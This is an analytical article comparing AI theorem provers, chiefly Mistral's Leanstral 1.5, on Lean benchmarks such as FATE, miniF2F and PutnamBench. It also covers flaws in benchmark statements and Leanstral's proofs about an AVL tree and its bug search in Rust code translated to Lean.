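### What a problem-by-problem comparison would add

Leanstral and Seed-Prover attempted the same problems, so their results aren't independent. Both probably solved the easy ones and missed the hardest. Only the problems that exactly one prover solved help show which is better, and a list of the problems each one solved would be enough to count them.

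On FATE-H, Leanstral missed 13 problems and Seed-Prover missed 20. How strongly this favors Leanstral depends on how many of the same problems they both missed. If Leanstral solved everything Seed-Prover did and seven more problems, the lead would be strong evidence for Leanstral. Were the provers equally good, each of those seven would be like a coin toss, and a coin lands on the same side seven times in a row only about 1.6% of the time. If the two missed entirely different problems, Leanstral alone would have solved 20 and Seed-Prover alone 13. A fair coin tossed 33 times gives a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, so the lead would be unremarkable.

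Even a list of the problems each prover solved could not show that the lead on FATE-X is more than chance. The lead is one problem, so the number of problems that only one of the two provers solved is odd. If each of those problems had been equally likely to go to either prover, one prover would still have finished at least one problem ahead.

The list would still be useful because it could show whether Leanstral struggles with the 38 FATE-X problems that add new definitions, or whether the two provers together would solve many more problems than either does alone. Mistral AI's post gives only totals.

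### Much higher scores by October

Leanstral's FATE-X score was well behind the best by October 2026, when Li and colleagues published results for four newer or larger models. As in their PutnamBench tests, they ran each model both alone in a coding agent and inside Maestro, with one attempt per problem and no web access.

| Model | Coding agent alone | Maestro: proved | Maestro: shown false | Maestro: undecided |
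|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54 | 79 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73 | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77 | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 84 | 6 | 10 |

Even the weakest coding agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, solved 20 more problems than Leanstral. The two models had tied on PutnamBench. The gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Leanstral's strength in competition mathematics doesn't seem to carry over fully to PhD-level algebra. Leanstral is a small model and may have less room for specialised knowledge, or Mistral may have trained it on less material of this kind.

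Li and colleagues also tested a simpler system on FATE-X that splits difficult theorems into lemmas but never revises the larger plan. It solved 76 problems with Claude Fable 5, one fewer than the coding agent alone, and 72 with GPT-5.6 Sol, two more than the agent. Maestro's gains of 14 problems with each model must therefore come mostly from its coordinator revising plans, not from splitting theorems.

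### False statements lower the maximum score

Maestro disproved six of the 100 FATE-X statements, and Lean checked each disproof, so the highest possible score on that version of the benchmark is 94. In repeated runs with Claude Fable 5, Maestro averaged 92.3 and never solved fewer than 91, so its best run solved at least 93. All eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested on FATE-X scored zero, but Maestro's scores are now close to the maximum.

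One of the false statements concerns rings, which are number systems with addition and multiplication. In a division ring, every element except 0 has an inverse, so one can divide by it. The original problem is to prove that x² = x for every x in a ring that isn't a division ring, given that x² = x for every x without an inverse. The Lean version has "not a field" instead of "not a division ring". A field is a division ring in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the Lean version also covers division rings in which the order matters.

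The quaternions are one of these. They extend the complex numbers with further square roots of −1, and the order of multiplication can change the result. Only 0 lacks an inverse, and 0² = 0, so the quaternions satisfy every condition in the Lean statement. But i² is −1, not i, so the conclusion is false.

Two more statements were mistranslated. One is about irreducible polynomials, which don't factor into simpler ones, and it accidentally includes the constant 2. The remaining three are faithful translations of false claims, such as an inequality stated for all commutative rings that holds only for some. Such errors remained even though two expert reviewers had each spent more than 20 hours checking the benchmark, with help from outside specialists.

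FATE-H also has at least one unprovable statement, which *M2F* reports finding when its system failed to prove it. Several language models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had missed the error when the researchers asked them to check the statement.

These errors barely affect a comparison between provers that attempted the same statements. Out of 94 provable problems, Leanstral's 34 solutions come to 36% and Seed-Prover's 33 come to 35%. But if Mistral used a later version with corrections, Leanstral had up to six more provable problems than Seed-Prover, and solving one of them would be enough to account for its lead. The scoring rule could also matter, because Leanstral learned during training to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Mistral does not say in its post whether a disproof counts as a solution on FATE.

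### miniF2F no longer ranks the best provers

miniF2F contains competition problems in two sets, one for validation and one for testing. Developers normally use the validation set while they adjust a system and then report its score on the test set. The 244 test problems range from routine school algebra to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

One of the hardest problems comes from the 1984 IMO. The task is to prove that if positive odd integers a < b < c < d satisfy ad = bc, and a + d and b + c are both powers of 2, then a = 1. For example, 1, 3, 5 and 15 meet these conditions because 1 × 15 = 3 × 5, 1 + 15 = 16 and 3 + 5 = 8.

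This was one of two test problems that Goedel-Architect missed when it worked without guidance. Chung and colleagues then gave it informal proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and several more attempts, and it solved both. They believe Goedel-Architect was the first Lean prover to solve all 244 test problems. The previous record was 243, set by the original Seed-Prover, the predecessor of Seed-Prover 1.5. Leanstral 1.5 later solved every problem in both sets, but the post does not mention guidance or give the number of attempts.

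A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve all or nearly all of it, and small differences between scores then depend on one or two problems. The table shows each system's scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench. Chung and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts per problem in the two single-model tests and used a sample of 200 PutnamBench problems.

| System | miniF2F test set | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
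| Goedel-Architect, guided | 244 of 244 | 88.8% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 244 of 244 | 87.4% |
| Seed-Prover, original version | 243 of 244 | 50.4% |
| Goedel-Architect, unguided | 242 of 244 | 75.6% |
| Hilbert | 242 of 244 (calculated) | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Lean and a search tool | 237 of 244 (calculated) | 54.5% of the sample |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash without tools | 165 of 244 (calculated) | 6.5% of the sample |

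The original Seed-Prover beats Hilbert by one problem on miniF2F but trails it by about 20 percentage points on PutnamBench. Compared with the same DeepSeek model running as a single agent with tools, Goedel-Architect's planning adds only 5 problems on miniF2F but more than 20 percentage points on the PutnamBench sample. miniF2F can still distinguish a weak prover from a good one, as the last row shows, but a perfect score is little help in comparing Leanstral with the other leading systems.

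### Statements that are too easy

The perfect scores do show that the versions of miniF2F used for them contain no false statements, since a sound kernel would not accept a proof of one. But a bad translation can also make a problem too easy. Suppose a problem about integers includes the condition n + 3 = 2, so that n is −1. If the translator declares n as a natural number, Lean accepts this:

```
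theorem too_easy (n : ℕ) (h : n + 3 = 2) : n = 100 := by omega
```

No natural number satisfies the condition, so any conclusion follows from it, and the tactic `omega` finds the contradiction immediately. Unlike a false statement, which lowers the highest possible score, a statement like this gives every prover an easy point, and the result doesn't show that the problem was flawed.

Different provers may also have attempted different statements. The first Lean version of miniF2F was for Lean 3, and several groups have since produced Lean 4 versions with their own corrections. Mistral AI does not say in its post which version it used to test Leanstral. The scores are 242, 243 and 244, so correcting a single statement could change the order. Such defects are common enough in Lean benchmarks that *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) is devoted to them and to failures in how researchers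 evaluate provers.

### Newer olympiad problems

Recent competitions offer harder problems that models are less likely to have seen in training. Goedel-Architect solved three of the six problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its models' training data ended. On the 2026 IMO, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved one of the six problems when run in a coding agent and five when run in Maestro. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in both.

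Two teams can test the same model on the same problems and report very different results if they use different reasoning settings. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved zero to two of the six IMO problems in a coding agent. At the highest setting, it solved all six in each of three runs.

With only six problems, scores are also imprecise. For a prover that solves half of them, the standard error is about 20 percentage points, four times as large as for Leanstral's FATE-X score. Lean-IMO-Bench has 60 problems, but it is nearly saturated too. Maestro proved 59 of them with three of its four models and showed that the remaining one was false. Mistral AI's post has no Leanstral scores on any of these newer sets.

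## Checking real programs and finding bugs

Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 mainly for mathematics, but its July post also describes two jobs on ordinary software. The model proved a limit on how long it takes to update a common data structure, and it found 11 genuine bugs in a search of 57 code repositories. These cases show what Leanstral 1.5 can do, but Mistral did not publish matching runs of the March model or of a rival, so they don't measure how much it improved.

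### How a program's behaviour becomes a theorem

Because Lean is also a programming language, a theorem can refer directly to a program. The function below looks for a number in a list and counts the comparisons it makes:

```
def search (x : ℕ) : List ℕ → Bool × ℕ
  | [] => (false, 0)
  | y :: ys =>
    if x = y then (true, 1)
    else ((search x ys).1, (search x ys).2 + 1)

theorem search_correct (x : ℕ) (l : List ℕ) :
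    (search x l).1 = true ↔ x ∈ l := by sorry

theorem search_steps (x : ℕ) (l : List ℕ) :
    (search x l).2 ≤ l.length := by sorry
```

The function returns a pair, where `.1` is the answer and `.2` is the number of comparisons. `search_correct` means the answer is "true" exactly when the number is in the list, and `search_steps` means the function never makes more comparisons than the list has entries. A proof of either theorem covers every possible list, not just the ones someone tests.

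Such a proof still depends on the software that runs the program. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

### The AVL-tree proof

An AVL tree stores keys in order so that a program can find any of them quickly. Each node holds one key, with smaller keys below it on the left and larger ones on the right. A search starts at the top and moves down one level at a time, so the time it takes depends on the tree's height. In a plain search tree, inserting 1, 2, 3 and so on creates a chain with one key per level.

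AVL trees avoid this by requiring that the heights of each node's two subtrees differ by at most one, a rule that Wikipedia's *AVL tree* gives as part of the definition. When an insertion breaks the rule, the program rearranges a few nodes. After inserting 1, 2 and 3, for example, it moves 2 to the top and puts 1 and 3 below it.

The rule keeps the tree shallow. The smallest AVL tree of height h has a top node, one subtree of height h − 1 and one of height h − 2, so its number of keys is

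N(h) = 1 + N(h − 1) + N(h − 2)

Starting from N(0) = 0 and N(1) = 1, this gives 2, 4, 7, 12 and so on. N(29) is 1,346,268, so a tree with a million keys can't have more than 28 levels.

Leanstral proved that an insertion takes at most 48 steps per unit of height, plus a constant. For a million keys, that is at most 1,344 steps plus the constant (calculated). It also related the height to the number of keys, n, and proved that insertion and deletion take O(log n) time. Doubling the number of keys therefore raises the maximum height by one or two levels.

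A bound like this normally comes from induction. Suppose that inserting a key into any tree of height h − 1 or less takes at most 48(h − 1) + c steps, where c is the constant. To insert a key into a tree of height h, the program inserts it into one of the two subtrees and then does some work at the top node. If that work never exceeds 48 steps, the total is at most 48h + c. The laborious part is checking every rebalancing case. The whole proof took Leanstral 2.7 million tokens and 22 context compactions.

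The programmer counts the steps by hand, as in `search`. Mistral AI mentions a tool called TimeM, presumably the one in CSLib, Lean's computer science library. CSLib's documentation warns that Lean does not check the counts against the number of steps the program actually takes. *CSLib* (2026), a paper on the library, acknowledges that a user could get the counts wrong by accident. If the `+ 1` were missing from `search`, one could prove that it never makes more than one comparison, however long the list.

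Mistral AI calls the tree "a real implementation" but does not say in the post whose it is or who added the step counts. AVL trees date from 1962, and proofs about them in other proof assistants have been public for years, so Leanstral may have seen similar arguments in training. The proof is therefore better evidence that Leanstral can persist on a long task than that it can reason about unfamiliar code.

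### Translating Rust into Lean

Most software isn't written in Lean, so the bug search began with a translation. Aeneas is a tool that converts programs from Rust, a language popular for software that must be fast and secure, into Lean. This Rust function adds 1 to a number in place:

```
fn add_one(x: &mut u32) { *x += 1; }
```

Aeneas turns it into something like this:

```
def add_one (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1#u32
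```

The Lean version takes the old number and returns the new one, without changing anything in memory. This works because Rust doesn't let one part of a program change a value while another part is using it. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains that Aeneas relies on this restriction to produce code that doesn't refer to pointers or memory, which makes proofs much simpler.

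*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) lists three possible outcomes for the `Result` of a translated function: `ok` with a value, `fail` for a crash, and `div` if the function never finishes. A proof that a function always returns `ok` therefore rules out crashes and endless loops. For example, it rules out adding 1 to a `u32` that is already at its maximum of 4,294,967,295, which would return `fail`.

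The translation could contain mistakes. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) checked for them by running each Rust program and its Lean translation on the same inputs and comparing the results. Of the 2,356 programming problems they attempted, 2,045 passed this comparison and every earlier stage. Mistral does not describe a similar check in its post, but a developer can test any reported bug by running the original Rust code.

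### What the bug search found

After the translation, Leanstral read the code, guessed its intended behavior, and wrote properties that the code should satisfy. It had four attempts to prove each property. If all four failed, it had four more to prove the negation, which would show that the code violated the property.

Across the 57 repositories, Leanstral found 47 violated properties. Mistral AI reports that 11 of them (23%) pointed to genuine bugs, 5 of which nobody had reported on GitHub. That makes more than three false alarms for every genuine bug.

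A false alarm can come from a valid proof when the property being checked leaves out a necessary condition. Suppose a function divides a bill by the number of guests, and Leanstral generates the property that the function never fails. The function fails with zero guests, so Leanstral can correctly disprove the property. But if the rest of the program only calls the function when there is at least one guest, there is no bug. The property should have included "at least one guest" as a condition.

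A wrong guess about what code is meant to do can also hide a bug. For example, a shop may give a discount on orders of €100 or more, but the programmer wrote "more than 100" by mistake. A model that infers the intention from the code may write the property "orders above €100 get a discount" and then prove it. Klaus and colleagues treat writing specifications as a central engineering task. In Mistral's search, a model wrote the specifications without any from the programmers.

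A 23% success rate could still be useful, because the 36 false alarms come to fewer than one per repository and a disproof usually supplies an input that a developer can try. The post does not give the total number of properties, so readers can't tell how many Leanstral proved or left undecided. It also omits who judged the 11 bugs to be genuine and what the search cost.

### An overflow at the largest 64-bit number

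The post describes only one of the bugs in detail, which was in a small Rust library called varinteger. According to Docs.rs' *Crate varinteger*, the library converts unsigned and signed integers to bytes and back. For signed integers it uses zigzag encoding, which gives small codes to positive and negative numbers close to zero. A positive number p becomes 2p and a negative number n becomes 2|n| − 1, according to the documentation for Protocol Buffers, a data format that uses the same encoding. So 0, −1, 1 and −2 become 0, 1, 2 and 3.

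To decode an even number, one halves it. To decode an odd number, one can add 1, halve the result and make it negative, so 3 becomes 4, then 2, then −2. The largest unsigned 64-bit number is odd:

18,446,744,073,709,551,615

Adding 1 gives 2⁶⁴, which doesn't fit in 64 bits. The correct answer is −9,223,372,036,854,775,808, the smallest signed 64-bit number. Materialize, a database company, uses this pair as an example in its documentation of the encoding. In varinteger, the addition crashed the program in debug mode, which developers use for testing. In release mode, the sum silently wraps around to 0, so applying the rest of the rule would give 0 instead of the correct answer. Halving before adding avoids the problem.

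In the Lean translation, the addition returns `fail`, so this one input disproves the property that decoding always succeeds. Mistral AI argues that testing and fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of generated inputs) would typically miss such a case. A purely random 64-bit input would almost never be the largest one, but the claim is doubtful because testers and fuzzing tools commonly try the largest and smallest values deliberately.

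Li and colleagues' work on Maestro provides a more convincing example. They asked it to write and verify push–relabel, an algorithm that finds the maximum flow through a network. The specification handled duplicate connections differently from the textbook definition. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the standard algorithm, which passed every test another model had devised. The error became apparent only when part of the proof failed and an agent found a network on which the code violated the specification. With Opus 5, Maestro then repaired the code and proved it correct.

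Varinteger's overflow also needed little reasoning, since it involves one addition and no loop. Klaus and colleagues used the provers Aleph and Aristotle on cryptographic Rust code and found them reliable on conditions and simple arithmetic. People still had to supply loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. The evidence is limited to two theorems that Aleph proved and some informal experiments, but it suggests that overflows are among the easier bugs for such a search to find.

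### The March demonstrations

Mistral AI included two demonstrations in its March post as well, but on different tasks. In one, a user's code had stopped compiling in a test version of Lean 4.29, which was too new to be in the model's training data. The code introduced `T2` as another name for a list of true-or-false values:

```
def T2 := List Bool
```

The tactic `rw`, which replaces one expression with another, could no longer find its pattern because a `def` can hide what a name stands for. The March Leanstral built a small test to reproduce the error and suggested replacing `def` with `abbrev`, which makes the name transparent to Lean.

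For the other demonstration, Mistral gave the model a Rocq definition of a small teaching language. Leanstral translated it into Lean, along with some statements about programs in the language, and proved those statements without seeing the original proofs. One of the programs adds 2 to a variable X. The theorem is that if X equals n beforehand, it equals n + 2 afterwards.

That is far easier than the AVL-tree proof, but the difference between the two tasks doesn't measure progress, because nobody has published an attempt by the March model at the AVL-tree proof or the 57 repositories. It might have managed some of the same work. Companies also choose which demonstrations to publish, so readers can't tell from a few successes how often a model fails.

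### Rivals' scores on verified code

Verina, AlgoVeri and NTP4VC are benchmarks for verified code. Verina and AlgoVeri provide formal specifications, and in Li and colleagues' tests each system had to write both the program and its proof. NTP4VC contains statements from the verification of real software. In the table, the coding agents and Maestro used the same four models as on PutnamBench. In EasyProver, Ganguly and colleagues' system, Claude Fable 5 can delegate parts of a proof to other agents. Goedel-Code-Prover is a model trained specifically to prove code correct.

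| System | Verina (189 tasks) | AlgoVeri (77 tasks) | NTP4VC (600 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents alone | 189 | 69 to 71 | 574 to 589 |
| Maestro | 189 | 75 to 76 | 586 to 589, plus 11 disproved |
| EasyProver | 189, including any disproved | 77, including any disproved | 588, plus 9 disproved |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | 130 | 48 | Not given |

Leanstral is missing from both papers' comparisons with earlier systems, and Mistral's posts give no score on a code benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues cite Leanstral's perfect miniF2F score and its method of trying to disprove what it can't prove, but they didn't run the model. Goedel-Code-Prover's results suggest that a specialised model won't necessarily get a perfect score on Verina.

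The best systems solve nearly all the problems in these benchmarks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis, reports an almost equally high score on another set, where GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks with up to 50 model calls per task. But high scores don't mean that everyday software is easy to verify. *P³* (2026) points out that Verina and AlgoVeri consist mostly of short textbook or contest problems with a single function, while real programs have many functions that share data.

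These benchmarks would also leave out the hardest part of Mistral's bug search, which was guessing the specification. Most of them supply it, as *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) observes. A good score would show that Leanstral can prove properties of code, but not that it would raise fewer false alarms.

Ganguly and colleagues built a test set, AEGIS, that more closely resembles the bug search. A model writes Rust solutions to programming problems, Aeneas translates them, and another agent writes properties for a prover to prove or disprove. That agent also sees the original problem, so it doesn't have to infer the code's purpose from the code alone. EasyProver, which solves nearly all the problems in the older benchmarks, proved only 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 properties (52.7%) when given 30 minutes for each. It did best on edge cases such as the varinteger overflow, proving 84.1% of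 those properties. It did worst on explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees, proving 31.0%.
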